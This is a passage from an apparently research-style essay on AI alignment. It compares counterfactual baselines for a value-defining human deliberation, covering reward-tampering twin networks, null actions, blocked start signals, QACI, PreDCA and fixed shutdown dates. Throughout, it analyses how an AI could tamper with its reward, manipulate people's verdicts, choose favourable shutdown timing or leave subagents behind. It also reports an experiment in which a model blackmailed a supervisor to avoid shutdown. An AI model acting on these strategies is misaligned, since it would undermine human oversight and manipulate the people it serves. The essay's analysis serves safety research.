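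When the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", an average of 5.2. It does average 5.2 in the half of cases where the mother would have given the same answer. In the other half, it fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0. Its default policy leads to the mother, but the agent only has to predict that policy, not carry it out. If the parents are sure to agree, it therefore asks the father, as the standard agent does, because his answer is equally good evidence of hers.

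The choice of default determined what counted as correct. If the default had led to the father, the standard agent would have lost nothing in the third case, and an agent that obeyed the mother would have averaged 2.25. The standard agent's other two failures do not depend on which parent is right. The four wasted steps in the first case reduced its reward by 0.4 under either reward function, and in the second case both parents say "doctor", so taking the money is a mistake by either parent's standard. A default of standing still would have been worse than visiting either parent. An agent that visits nobody keeps the even mixture, so the construction would assign that mixture to all four environments, and the agent would take the money even when both parents would say "doctor". The process would be uninfluenceable but would learn nothing. A deliberation avoids this only if people would reach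 and record a verdict without prompting from the AI.

### The twin diagram and the safe policy

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) reach a similar design using causal diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. They focus on the implemented reward function, the program that actually computes an agent's reward and that a user may update from time to time. In their example, an agent in a gridworld should bring diamonds to a goal area, but the program initially rewards rocks instead. Visiting the user's square corrects the program. Stepping on either of two other squares flips a reward between −1 and +1, one square for rocks and the other for diamonds. A standard agent gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and then collecting everything.

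The remedy is to draw the episode twice, in what they call a twin network. One copy contains the agent's real actions and the states they lead to. In the other, a fixed, non-optimised "safe policy" chooses the actions, and the user updates the reward function in response to those. The agent's reward at time t is

$$R(S_t;\, \tilde\Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the real state and $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function from the imaginary copy. No arrow leads from the real actions to $\tilde\Theta_t$, so the agent cannot raise its score by flipping the settings or by avoiding the user. In the example, the safe policy goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes updates can predict that the program would then reward diamonds, and it collects diamonds.

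Everitt and colleagues compare this with an agent that tries to infer the user's intentions directly from the user's behaviour. The designers of such an agent have to specify how intentions give rise to behaviour, and if they model the user as roughly rational, the agent will misinterpret data it has tampered with. Instead of this model, the counterfactual agent needs to know how the user's updates come about, which it can learn by observation if the causes are stable and work the same way in both copies.

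That condition is easy to meet in a short episode but harder over a century. While the AI has done little, real people are a good guide to how their counterparts in the baseline world would think. After fifty years with an active and powerful AI, they may have different jobs, friends and worries, and what they say may be poor evidence about people who lived with an idle one. Because the cut time stays at zero, the real world becomes less like the baseline world over time, and the advantage of having a similar baseline shrinks.

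The formal result also assumes that the agent's reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues note that without this assumption, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Human opinions are not private in this sense, because people vote, trade and fight according to what they believe. An AI that pursues $V_0$ cannot change its goal by changing people's minds, but it may still want to change their minds to influence what they do.

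### Interrogation and ignored corrections

Everitt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the real reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. They admit that this can be dangerous, since an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to find out more. The danger is larger with a long deliberation, because nobody has yet reached the verdict and an AI would gain much from learning it early. It might, for example, isolate a few thousand people from its influence and rush them through the deliberation.

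A partial answer is that most verdicts people might reach would condemn such methods. An agent that is unsure of its goal has to plan for several possible goals, and Everitt and colleagues suggest this may make it more careful about side effects. This protection is only as good as the AI's initial beliefs about what people value. It is weakest at the start, when the AI knows least about those values and has the most to gain from learning them.

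Their other admitted limit is that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. *Simplified explanation of stratification* gives a clear example. Suppose people rewrite the paper because they have seen the AI behaving badly. If the AI had done nothing, they would have left the paper alone, so the AI keeps the old utility function even though the people have learned something true and important about it. The post concludes that it may be fundamentally hard to distinguish people who learn from an AI from people it has manipulated, because both look the same in a causal diagram.

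Armstrong accepts that the policy counterfactual is unsuitable if humans are to control the agent in the actual world. In the later paper, Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must work out a great deal rigorously in advance. That is a lot to ask of designers who chose a deliberation because they did not trust themselves to write down the right values.

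One way to restore control is what Armstrong calls a causal counterfactual. A person decides whether to press a button that selects $R_1$ over $R_0$. Very rarely, a quantum event presses the button automatically, and equally rarely another event blocks it. The agent's reward depends only on these two events, which nobody can influence. If the button goes down, it wasn't blocked, so only the automatic press can have occurred, and the agent pursues $R_1$. In practice it obeys the person but has no reason to influence the decision. However, until it sees whether the button goes down, it spends half its effort preparing for the remote possibility that the button fails. The method also relies on the real decision of whoever is at the button, so it gives up the protected verdict that the baseline world was meant to supply.

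Everitt and colleagues would keep the counterfactual and add an override. Their combined agent plans as if its present learning process will stay in place, so it has no reason to prevent people from replacing that process. If the counterfactual causes trouble, the user can switch to a process that returns the current reward function. This seems better for a deliberation, because the verdict remains the goal unless somebody intervenes. But an agent that ignores future replacements also has no reason to protect the override from accidents, and the designers still have to decide who may use it.

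### Doing nothing or only learning

Armstrong names two standard candidates for the default policy. One is an inactive agent, which always chooses a null action that has no impact. The other is a pure learning agent, which follows a script to find out which reward function the human would choose. The method requires a "reasonable" default, meaning one that designers know will lead to a choice with desirable properties.

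An inactive default gives people the most independence and the least help. They never hear an argument from the AI or use its answers to test a factual belief, and they get none of the wealth or medicine that might give them time to reflect. If they make a mistake that the AI could easily have pointed out, $V_0$ contains the mistake. The AI in the real world may detect the mistake, but it still has to pursue the mistaken verdict unless the people in the baseline world included an instruction such as "and correct our factual errors". The deliberation may also never happen if the plan relied on the AI to organise it.

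A pure learning default solves the problem of the silent gridworld, because the agent goes and asks. The safe policy that goes to the user and stays there and "east, east, east" are both defaults of this type. The method's main demonstrations therefore don't test the null actions that most people would think of first.

The distortion here comes from the questions. A learner has no incentive to favour one answer over another, but it does have an incentive to get clear answers soon. People whom a very capable machine constantly questions may settle on a view earlier than they otherwise would, or come to hold the views that are easiest to state. The script also fixes whom the AI asks and how it words the questions, and for many moral questions the wording will affect the answer. Designers could reduce these effects by limiting the script to a few fixed questions at long intervals, but each limit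 brings the script closer to having the AI do nothing.

An unlimited learning policy could be much worse. *Simplified explanation of stratification* considers one that takes people apart to see what they prefer, but argues that the AI would not have to carry out that policy. If the resulting preferences would clearly condemn taking people apart, the AI will leave people whole and try to deduce what the process would have revealed.

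This reply protects real people from the default policy, but the AI would still pursue the values it would have extracted from frightened or dying people. The difference may be small if the process merely reads preferences that already exist. But if people form their values by reflecting, what happens to them in the meantime matters a great deal, and a terrible default is likely to produce a bad verdict even if nobody ever lives through that default. Inaction therefore seems the safer starting point for a long deliberation, perhaps with a small, publicly known procedure for recording what people conclude.

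### What counts as a null action

In a gridworld, the designers can add "stay put" to the list of actions, but it is much less clear what the agent should do as a null action elsewhere. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna listed how to define inaction outside toy environments as an open question. A Future of Life Institute article on side effects also notes that null actions are not always available or meaningful.

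For a system that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest an output that people would regard as doing nothing, such as an empty string. A commenter on *Simplified explanation of stratification* similarly proposes "no output along the output channel", and wonders what real-world problems this would cause. One problem is that the program still uses electricity and occupies hardware, and anyone who asks it a question receives a blank reply. These effects are generally small, but a blank reply to an urgent question may have a larger one. Another suggestion in the same discussion is to identify the null action from data that humans have collected, which would at least tie the definition to something people have seen.

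An agent that is already running a process poses a harder problem. Suppose an AI controls a power grid when its designers decide that it should pursue $V_0$. If the null actions start at that decision, the AI might stop sending instructions to the grid, and people would then deliberate about the future of humanity during a blackout.

The designers could instead start the baseline on the day the AI took over the grid, but if the human operators it replaced then left, the power would still fail. Experts could write a default that copies the previous operators, following a suggestion by Lindner and colleagues. This would keep the power on, but the AI would then be running the grid in the baseline world, and "null action" would mean whatever the experts had decided was neutral. That may be acceptable for a grid, where people broadly agree on what normal service is. It would be much harder to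 accept for an AI that already selects the news people read, since every way of selecting it, including the old one, favours some opinions over others.

The phrase "if it had done nothing" is also ambiguous. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes causal, evidential, closest-world and closest-model readings of such phrases. On the evidential reading, the AI treats its own inaction as a fact it has learned and works out what else is probably true. Capable machines are seldom inactive for no reason, so the most likely explanation might be a war, a power cut or a serious flaw that the engineers had found. The verdict would then come from a world where one of these things had happened.

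The causal reading uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operation, which sets the agent's action by stipulation and leaves everything earlier unchanged. This suits the null-action baseline better, because the purpose is to change only the AI's conduct. Armstrong and colleagues' formula also uses this operation when it inserts $\pi^0$ into each environment. Later events can still change, however, and people in the baseline world will soon notice that their machine is silent.

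### How people would react to an idle machine

A company that has spent billions on an AI will not leave it idle for a century. Its engineers would look for the fault, retrain the system, and replace it if that failed. The people whose verdict counts would then live alongside the replacement, which need not take null actions, so $V_0$ would include the replacement's influence even though it excludes the original AI's.

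Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a related problem that it credits to Armstrong. Two AIs share a task, and if either does nothing, the other takes over all of it. Each can reason that its own inaction would change almost nothing, and so count its impact as almost zero, although together they have a very large impact. In a deliberation, each AI could pursue a verdict that the other had shaped. A cut time of zero stops an AI from building its own backup, since an agent that never acts builds nothing, but it doesn't stop the manufacturer from running a thousand copies. The designers would have to specify whether "the agent" means one copy, all copies or every similar system. The more systems they make idle, the less the baseline world resembles the real one.

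Armstrong discussed people's reactions when writing about oracles, AIs that only answer questions. To remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate people, designers can have it answer as if nobody will read the answer. A reader suggested extending this to all of the oracle's future answers. The reply in the discussion *Oracle paper* was that someone who kept asking questions and finding the answers erased would probably behave in a very frustrated way, and that this frustrated world would then determine everything the oracle said. An AI that takes null actions throughout has the same difficulty, because its goal would come from people who have spent years dealing with an expensive machine that inexplicably does not work.

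*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) considers how people would react if an AI failed to start because of a very unlikely accident. They would doubt their estimate of the odds and probably try again. *Humans get different counterfactuals* offers a way to make the failure look ordinary. The signal that starts the AI has to pass two gates. The first lets it through 99% of the time, and the second fails only with a tiny probability ε. The AI's baseline is the world in which the second gate fails. People can't tell which gate has failed, so if the AI doesn't start, they assign a probability of about 1 − 100ε to the first gate having failed. If ε is one in a million, the first gate will not be the cause in about one in ten thousand failures.

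A failure with a probability of 1% gives people no reason to think that their whole picture of the world is wrong. It is also likely enough that they would plan for it, for example by buying insurance or agreeing beforehand not to try again at once. Designers could adapt this to null actions by announcing a 1% chance that the machine will start and then stay silent. This deals well with people's surprise at the silence, but less well with their impatience to restart the machine. An agreement not to restart it might hold for a month or a year, but to protect a deliberation that takes a century, it would have to bind people born after it was made, who could gain a great deal by breaking it.

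Another reply is to hide the AI's inactivity. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sealing the AI in a box so that people cannot see whether it is active, rather than to contain it. This is meant to ensure that any visible difference between the two worlds comes from the AI's decisions and not from its existence. The approach could work for a system that rarely needs to produce anything. It is hard to imagine this working for an AI that is supposed to act on humanity's verdict, because people would expect to see results. They might also argue differently if they believed a hidden AI could be at work among them.

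*Simplified explanation of stratification* suggests a different null option for cases where the AI's own inaction makes a bad counterfactual. The null option could be something other than an action of the AI, such as an event that would have prevented anyone from turning it on. People then wouldn't be puzzling over a machine that was running but silent.

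## The agent is never built or never switched on

If an idle machine disturbs the people around it, designers can remove it from the baseline world. They could imagine a history in which nobody builds the AI, or one in which engineers build it but it never starts. They could also use a deliberation that ends before the AI starts, so nobody has to imagine its absence.

A history in which nobody builds the AI gives the widest protection against its influence. Nobody wonders why the AI is silent, no investor demands a restart, and there is no need to define a null action. This history also removes the AI's influence from before the launch. Developers train a modern AI by running it and correcting its output, and by launch day it may have talked to thousands of testers. A baseline world that diverges from real history only at the launch keeps any beliefs those testers formed from talking to it.

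If the AI is built but never switched on, the baseline world has the same history as the actual world until the moment the AI would have started. The same engineers finish the same machine and the public hears the same announcements, but the start signal never arrives. Everything the AI learns about people as they were before that moment is therefore also true in the baseline world.

If the deliberation ends before the AI starts, the AI cannot influence the deliberators. This relies only on causes coming before their effects. Nobody has to guess what the deliberators would have concluded, because they have already concluded it. The weakness of this option, as the envelope example showed, is that people have not finished thinking when the AI is ready.

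### The blocked signal

Armstrong and Levinstein needed a world without the AI as the reference point for an impact measure. Their AI maximizes its success at an ordinary goal, such as filtering spam, minus a weighted penalty R for impact. The signal that turns the AI on travels along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. The AI has a low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X. The wire can be almost perfectly reliable, because a probability conditional on ¬X does not depend on how likely ¬X is.

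To keep chaotic details from counting as impact, the penalty compares probabilities. In one version, the designers describe each world w by a list $F_w$ of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is then

$$R = \max_w \big|P(F_w \mid X) - P(F_w \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

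An AI that took over the world would shift many of these probabilities. Suppose instead that it makes breakfast for a capricious voter, and the breakfast changes their vote and swings a very close election. That should not count as a high impact, because many other small things could have swung the election and nobody could have predicted that this one would.

A value-defining deliberation can use the wire without the penalty. The AI pursues the verdict people would reach given ¬X. Even an AI that treats its own inactivity as evidence would infer almost nothing from it about the rest of history, because the gas interrupts the signal at random. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that a causal counterfactual could replace conditional probability, but they keep conditional probability for simplicity. If the interruption is truly random, the two methods should give nearly the same result.

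Their reference world is harder to carry over to an AI that has to find out a verdict, because it comes from a prior distribution, while the AI has to learn about people after it starts. The AI can't add ¬X to everything it has observed, because in that world it would have observed nothing. It has to use its observations to improve its model of the world before the signal, then suppose that the gas blocked the signal, and predict forward from there. People who see the machine fail will probably try again, and their reaction is still a problem here, as it was for an idle agent.

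### Leake's question-answer interval

The AI safety researcher Tamsin Leake proposed a scheme that needs no imagined failure. It is called the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI.

A user sits at a computer. A simple program generates a large file of random data, perhaps a gigabyte, and sends it to the user as the question. The user thinks for a day and sends back a second file, the answer. The AI's designers have hard-coded it to do nothing until the answer arrives. The rest of its code then starts to run and pursue a goal.

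The random file has no meaning, but it marks a place in history because a gigabyte of random data is very unlikely to turn up anywhere else by accident. The AI's goal refers to what the user would have answered that same day if the file on the screen had instead contained a request for a utility function, padded with spaces to the same length.

A day is too short to settle the future of humanity, so the answer to one query can become the question in the next. The user writes down the day's progress, and the AI then supposes that the same user, at the start of the same day, received those notes instead of the random data. This continues until an answer begins with an agreed phrase saying that the work is done, followed by formal mathematics that the AI takes as the verdict. The user can also return an expression that contains further queries, and so set up networks of copies who read one another's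 notes. Leake recommends such networks in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* because, if a truck hits the user in one query, the copies further along can see that an answer is missing and work with the other answers.

A character in the dialogue objects that the AI would ask whichever question tricks the user into an easy answer. In Leake's solution, the AI does not write the questions. The first is a fixed request, and each later question is an earlier answer passed on unchanged.

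With null actions or a blocked signal, designers change what the AI does, or whether it runs, and ask how people would have carried on. QACI instead changes the question a person was given on a real day in the past. The AI wasn't running that day and isn't running in any of the imagined versions of it, so designers don't have to define doing nothing or explain why the AI failed to start.

The mathematics comes from Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. Their construction needs two programs. The first, f, splits a state of the world ω into the question file b and everything else, τ. The second, g, builds a world from τ and any other file b′ of the same length:

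$$f(\omega) = (b, \tau), \qquad g(b', \tau) = \omega'.$$

The result, ω′, is the real world with the question swapped. Many pairs of programs would pass this test, some of them absurd, so a pair gets more weight if it is simple, runs quickly, and produces worlds that share much of their past with the real one. The next step is to search the futures of ω′ for an answer. In this version the verdict is a function that scores the AI's possible actions, rather than the utility function over worlds used in earlier versions.

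The search for the answer might find the wrong answerer. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an early attempt at the mathematics, already describes this problem. If the definition can pick out a question and answer anywhere in history, including the future, then hostile AIs could fill the future with forgeries and control the result. The paper suggests strongly favouring answerers who are causally upstream of the AI. In the later version, the answer carries a cryptographic signature that should be very hard to forge, and the search keeps only the matches closest in time to the question. Leake hopes that human answers will then outweigh those of AIs that appear later.

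Someone could still launch a different AI on one of the imagined days, and Leake lists this as an open problem. The length of the chain makes it worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a dangerous launch on that day is one in a million, independently in each query. One query is then very safe. In a chain of a million, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 0.63.$$

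Parallel copies can outvote a garbled answer, but they would be less effective against an AI that had taken control of one link in the chain and wrote its answer to win over everyone who read it. Every query replays the same day, so the daily risk stays constant, whereas in a real deliberation lasting centuries it would probably grow as the technology improved.

### Kosoy's PreDCA

Leake took the idea of a user fixed in the AI's past from Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher. Kosoy's protocol, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), uses no random file. The AI considers hypotheses about the whole universe and, for each one, works out which programs are running, which of those are agents, and what those agents want.

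The first step is to find the AI's precursors. An agent H is a precursor of the AI G if H could have followed some policy under which G's code would never have run. The world without the AI is therefore used only to identify people, not to determine the deliberation's verdict. An engineer who could have refused to start the program is a precursor, but someone born after the launch or an agent that the AI creates is not. The AI gains nothing by later altering people's minds, because only the unaltered people from before its launch count.

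Too many candidates pass this test, including animals and earlier AIs. Kosoy would have the AI sort the precursors with a rough classifier, perhaps one that uses a simple neuroscientific model of humans. The AI would reject any hypothesis with a malign precursor, such as a being that runs the AI inside a simulation to deceive it. To distinguish the user from other humans, Kosoy suggests looking for the causally nearest precursor, which is roughly the one whose response to the AI's first actions can get back to the AI soonest. A person who reads every symbol on the screen should be the nearest. The precursor test is still necessary, since otherwise the AI could create a new agent close by and make it the user.

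The AI then infers what the user wants by giving each utility function U a weight proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{q(U)}.$$

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U, and q(U) is the chance that a random policy would do at least as well by U as the user's actual policy does. If only one random policy in a thousand does as well, U gains a factor of a thousand, which roughly offsets ten extra bits of description. The result is a utility function for the user at one instant. PreDCA gives the user no time to reflect, so it suits a value-defining deliberation only if the values that reflection would produce are already implicit in the person.

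The definition of a precursor has trouble with the most ordinary case, in which a hypothesis states outright that H builds G. Supposing that H refuses contradicts the hypothesis, and the theory has no way to continue from a contradiction. Kosoy repairs this by also considering slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave H's choice open. Kosoy lists possible holes in this definition among the main concerns about PreDCA, along with the difficulty of building the classifier. Another concern is that an AI confident of having found its user will defer to that person only as far as the inferred utility function demands.

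PreDCA depends on a theory from Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about how an agent can reason about a universe that contains it. In a later review of that work, Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment. She also wrote that the strongest objection to the theory was its monotonicity principle, which implies, roughly, that an agent can never prefer that a computation not run. People do want some things, such as suffering, not to happen at all. Every solution she knew to this problem required accepting something philosophically strange.

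### How far back to alter history

A history without the AI has to diverge from the real one somewhere, and philosophers who study counterfactuals have argued over where. As *Of Miracles and Interventions* explains, David Lewis judged what would have happened without an event by looking at worlds where a small miracle shortly beforehand prevents it. James Woodward prefers an intervention on the event itself. Pearl also works with interventions. His theory grew out of the structural equations econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s, and he defends it against Lewis's possible-worlds approach.

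For a switch, it hardly matters whether we use Lewis's approach or Pearl's. Lewis's miracle interrupts the signal a moment before it arrives, and Pearl's intervention sets the switch to "off". But people build an AI over several years. Lewis's approach favours a late, small change, so in the closest world the AI might be lost to a disk failure the week before launch, and the team would start again. With Pearl's approach, the result depends on which variable the designers set. If they stipulate that no finished AI exists on launch day and leave everything earlier alone, the engineers will remember completing a machine that has vanished. If they stipulate that the project was never funded, the world is coherent, but it has had years to diverge from the real one.

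| Change to history | What the deliberators find |
|---|---|
| The start signal fails | A finished machine that they can try again |
| The final training run fails | A team with the plans and the budget to repeat it |
| The project never gets its money | The same engineers and computers at work elsewhere |
| Nobody discovers the methods behind it | No such AI, and little reason to ask what one should want |

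An earlier change removes the AI more completely, but it also makes real people a weaker guide to the people who deliberate. If the change comes early enough, some people the designers know would never have been born. I don't see a principled way to pick one row of the table, so designers who want the AI gone would have to choose a date and defend it.

QACI needs a much smaller change, swapping one file and keeping everything else. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, while the extra weight that Leake and Persson give to a shared past resembles Lewis's preference for close worlds. The real user saw random data, so a user who finds a sensible question in the file can infer that the situation is hypothetical, much like the person in Christiano's formalization. In a dialogue, Leake raises the possibility that this would drive the user mad, and answers that some people understand the idea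 well enough to do the job anyway.

### Who fills the gap

If one company does not build a powerful AI, another may. The first company's engineers and computers would go elsewhere, and a competitor that had been a year behind would lead. The competitor's AI might have no protection against shaping its own goal. The first AI, working as designed in the real world, would then pursue a verdict that the competitor's AI had shaped in the baseline world.

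Designers could choose a substitute for the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein use one for a different purpose. In one of their designs, a substitute in the box, such as a human or a chatbot, sends a message if the AI fails to start, so a coherent message no longer proves that the AI is on. For a deliberation, the substitute could be a modest tool whose effects people already understand. It would replace the AI in the company's own laboratory but would leave open what competitors build.

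The alternative is to remove every similar system at once. Armstrong and Levinstein describe two AIs, Alice and Bob, aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so neither AI expects its own coordinate to have much impact. With both on, the laser hits the asteroid. Similarly, an AI could take its verdict from a world without other AIs.

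This works less well with a random wire than it seems. If two wires each fail independently once in a million starts, both fail together once in a trillion. Sabotage or a sudden government ban is a better explanation if it is any more likely than that. An AI that conditions on both failures would therefore take its verdict from a world of sabotage or emergency law, and adding more AIs makes the problem worse. Intervening on every switch avoids this inference, but the deliberators would still see a whole industry fail on the same day for no reason they could find.

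### What the deliberators would miss

If nobody in the baseline world ever planned to build the AI, people there have no need to decide what it should want. They may never hold the deliberation, which would leave the real AI with no verdict to pursue. If the AI exists but fails to start, they have a reason to deliberate, though they may well spend the first years repairing it. Before building the AI, designers could set up the deliberation with its own funding and a charter that applies whether or not the AI runs. The baseline world would then have to diverge from the real one after the deliberation was set up, which rules out the last two rows of the table.

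The deliberators also lose whatever the AI would have taught them. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that people might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had done something until it affected AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. This is a problem for an impact measure, because every action could count as a large impact, but in a deliberation some of these effects would be useful learning. People who live with a capable AI find out how it treats them, what they do with their time when it takes over their work, and whether they come to think it has interests of its own. Without the AI, they would have to imagine the answers, even though their verdict would govern a world that contains it.

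A deliberation that ends before the AI starts avoids several of these distortions. Its participants know that the AI is coming and that its goal depends on them, so they have good reason to deliberate. No competitor takes the AI's place, because nothing has been removed from the world. If the deliberation really took place, history is unaltered, and QACI alters only one file. However, AIs that people were already using can still affect the verdict, for example if the participants consulted an earlier model from the same company.

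The drawback is that the verdict contains no knowledge from after the launch, even if a chain of a million one-day queries provides more than 2,700 years of thought. A long deliberation that really happens includes more recent knowledge, but it delays the launch until it ends, and competitors may not wait.

This drawback can be partly avoided. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the user receives the AI's hypothesis about the world along with a possible action, and returns a function to evaluate it. Facts discovered later can enter as inputs if the user thought to leave room for them. It is harder to leave room for a change of values that comes from living through something.

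One objection in Leake's dialogue is that this locks in the values of one moment. The reply is that reasonable people do want to lock in their standards for how values should change. A reasonable user would not ask for everyone to watch the most popular television show of 2023, but might ask that people remain free to reflect and choose for themselves. That seems right but incomplete, because people who go on reflecting after the launch do so in a world with the AI in it. If the verdict is that the AI should follow their later conclusions, the AI can again gain by influencing them, unless the user has also specified a baseline world for that later reflection.

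## The agent is shut down at a given time

A deliberation that ends before the launch leaves out everything people learn from living with the AI. To include some of that experience, designers could pick a date T, say ten years after the launch. The AI would then pursue $V_T$, the verdict people would reach if it behaved as it really does until T and someone then switched it off.

The shutdown can be hypothetical or real. If it is hypothetical, the AI keeps working after time T and infers what people would have concluded if it had been shut down then. If it is real, people switch the AI off, finish deliberating, and restart it with their verdict as its goal.

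Nobody seems to have defended a fixed shutdown date for a value-defining deliberation. In the closest published remark, a commenter on *Simplified explanation of stratification* thinks of the null action as "turn yourself off and do nothing", but doesn't set a date in advance. The arguments for and against a fixed date therefore have to come mostly from the definition of $V_T$, and partly from research on oracles, shutdown and changing preferences.

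### What a shutdown date offers

"Off" is easier to define than "doing nothing", since anyone can check whether a machine is running. The deliberators also keep everything they have learned by T, including new science and first-hand knowledge of how the AI treats them.

The AI's prediction is also easier, because the real world and the baseline world share every event up to T and so diverge ten years later than they would with a cut time of zero. With a real shutdown, the AI doesn't have to predict anything, because it can read the verdict when it restarts, but people have to do without the AI while they deliberate.

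After T, the AI can no longer affect its goal. Its earlier actions are by then fixed facts about the environment, so the process is uninfluenceable for an agent that starts at T. An AI that had campaigned for an easy verdict for ten years would have no reason to continue.

### Influence before the cut

Before T, the AI has every reason to campaign, because $V_T$ includes all of its influence up to that date. Suppose people could reach an easy verdict, under which the AI can score b, or a hard one, under which it can score only a. Persuasion raises the probability of the easy verdict by δ at time T, and a fraction f of that shift survives until people reach their verdict. If the campaign costs c under either verdict, the AI gains by running it when

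$$\delta f\,(b - a) > c.$$

With the banker's 10 and the doctor's 1, a campaign that raises the final probability of the easy verdict by five percentage points adds 0.05 × (10 − 1) = 0.45 in expected value, so it is worthwhile if it causes any loss smaller than that.

A shutdown helps if f is small. If people lose half of the shift every ten years, a shift of 50 percentage points shrinks to about 0.05 of a point after a century. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which f is zero. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he rates at −100 before he believes them and at +100 afterwards. Over three steps his ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises them converts him. But Bob returns to his original views after one step in which the system does nothing. If someone switched the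 system off at T and asked for Bob's verdict a step later, it would have gained nothing by converting him.

Real people do not recover so quickly, and an AI that knows T can choose kinds of influence that last. People may forget a speech within a year, but a school curriculum shapes the views of a generation, who may pass them on to their children. The AI would therefore do best to run campaigns with short-lived effects just before T and start those with slow-growing effects as early as possible. If the deliberation continues for a century after T, only the slow-growing effects matter much, and these are the hardest to recognise as manipulation.

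The AI can also arrange for things to happen after it is off. It could schedule messages, endow a foundation, persuade people to sign long contracts, or build a successor. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) allows for successors in its formal model by counting an AI as shut down only if all its subagents have stopped too. It treats this as separate from the AI's decision to obey. An AI might decide to obey but be unable to shut down completely because it has already created subagents that refuse. Designers could define "off" this way for $V_T$, but that would still leave in place any contracts people had signed and any foundation they now ran themselves.

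Carey and Everitt also consider an AI that makes itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off. They call an agent *cautious* if shutting it down would leave people, in expectation, no worse off than at some neutral level. They prove that a cautious agent benefits the human if it also obeys shutdown requests and ensures that the human makes one whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. In a deliberation, caution would prevent the AI from leaving people in a crisis when it shuts down at T.

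It would not protect their opinions. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent that meets all these conditions could still manipulate people's moods or preferences if it also did enough good. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. An AI that pursued $V_T$ could likewise do ten years of excellent work and use people's gratitude to steer their verdict.

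*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the system down at 5 pm. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It was trying to stay on rather than to shape a verdict, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about $V_T$.

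### Plans that must be safe to interrupt

Turner set a related requirement for impact measures, called shutdown safety. A measure should penalise any plan that would have a large impact if someone disabled the agent halfway through. For example, it should penalise a plan to juggle bombs, even if the agent is a skilled juggler, because the bombs would fall if the agent were disabled.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* argues that attainable utility preservation meets the requirement. The measure already uses inaction rollouts, and an agent on standby affects the world much as one that is off does. In one gridworld, the agent has to cross a dog's path without running over the dog. It waits to step into the path until so little of its plan remains that stopping there would incur no penalty.

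Shutdown safety applies to every moment at which someone might disable the agent, while $V_T$ concerns only one. The two are still connected. Let $d(V, V')$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that V and V′ give to any set of verdicts. Then

$$d(V_0, V_T) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d(V_t, V_{t+1}).$$

Each term on the right compares taking one more action and then stopping with stopping immediately. Even if designers could keep every term below one in ten thousand, an AI that acted once a day for ten years could still shift the probability of a verdict by up to 36.5 percentage points. A small limit on each action's effect is therefore not enough unless T is early.

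Turner's work does not include this bound, and Turner's measure would not enforce it. A single persuasive essay might change a century of argument with little effect on how well the agent could achieve its auxiliary goals.

Turner also notes that an agent could cheat by delaying its impact until after the period the measure covers. The proposed remedy is to penalise any action that does not advance the agent's goal more than doing nothing would. This would catch a spam filter that schedules messages for next year, because the messages do not help it filter spam. But an AI that pursues $V_T$ would avoid the penalty, because a message that leads people to an easier verdict does help it achieve its goal.

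### Choosing the date and moving it

Shutting the agent down at T = 0 gives $V_0$, and shutting it down after people have finished deliberating gives their actual verdict. Between those times, each extra year gives people more time to learn and the AI more time to persuade them.

Designers are unlikely to find a formula for the right date. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Each either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing. They also observe that one can retell the same mathematical example so that the influence seems welcome, which again shows how hard it is to tell learning from manipulation.

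The commenter on *Simplified explanation of stratification* suggested testing whether the AI is helping people learn by checking if they become confident sooner in the conclusion they would have reached without it. But an AI that passed this test would only bring $V_0$ forward, and the reason for choosing a later T is that some conclusions should change when people know more. After talking to Armstrong, the commenter recognised that he had this kind of change in mind, but was not sure it was desirable.

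The AI should not choose the shutdown date. Suppose opinion swings back and forth by itself, so that a shutdown on any given date is equally likely to lead to the easy verdict or the hard one. If the AI can choose among ten dates far enough apart to be independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to the easy verdict is $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, or about 99.9%, compared with 50% for a fixed date. It can then rig the verdict without persuading anyone. Letting the operators decide when to switch it off has a similar weakness, because the AI can influence their timing.

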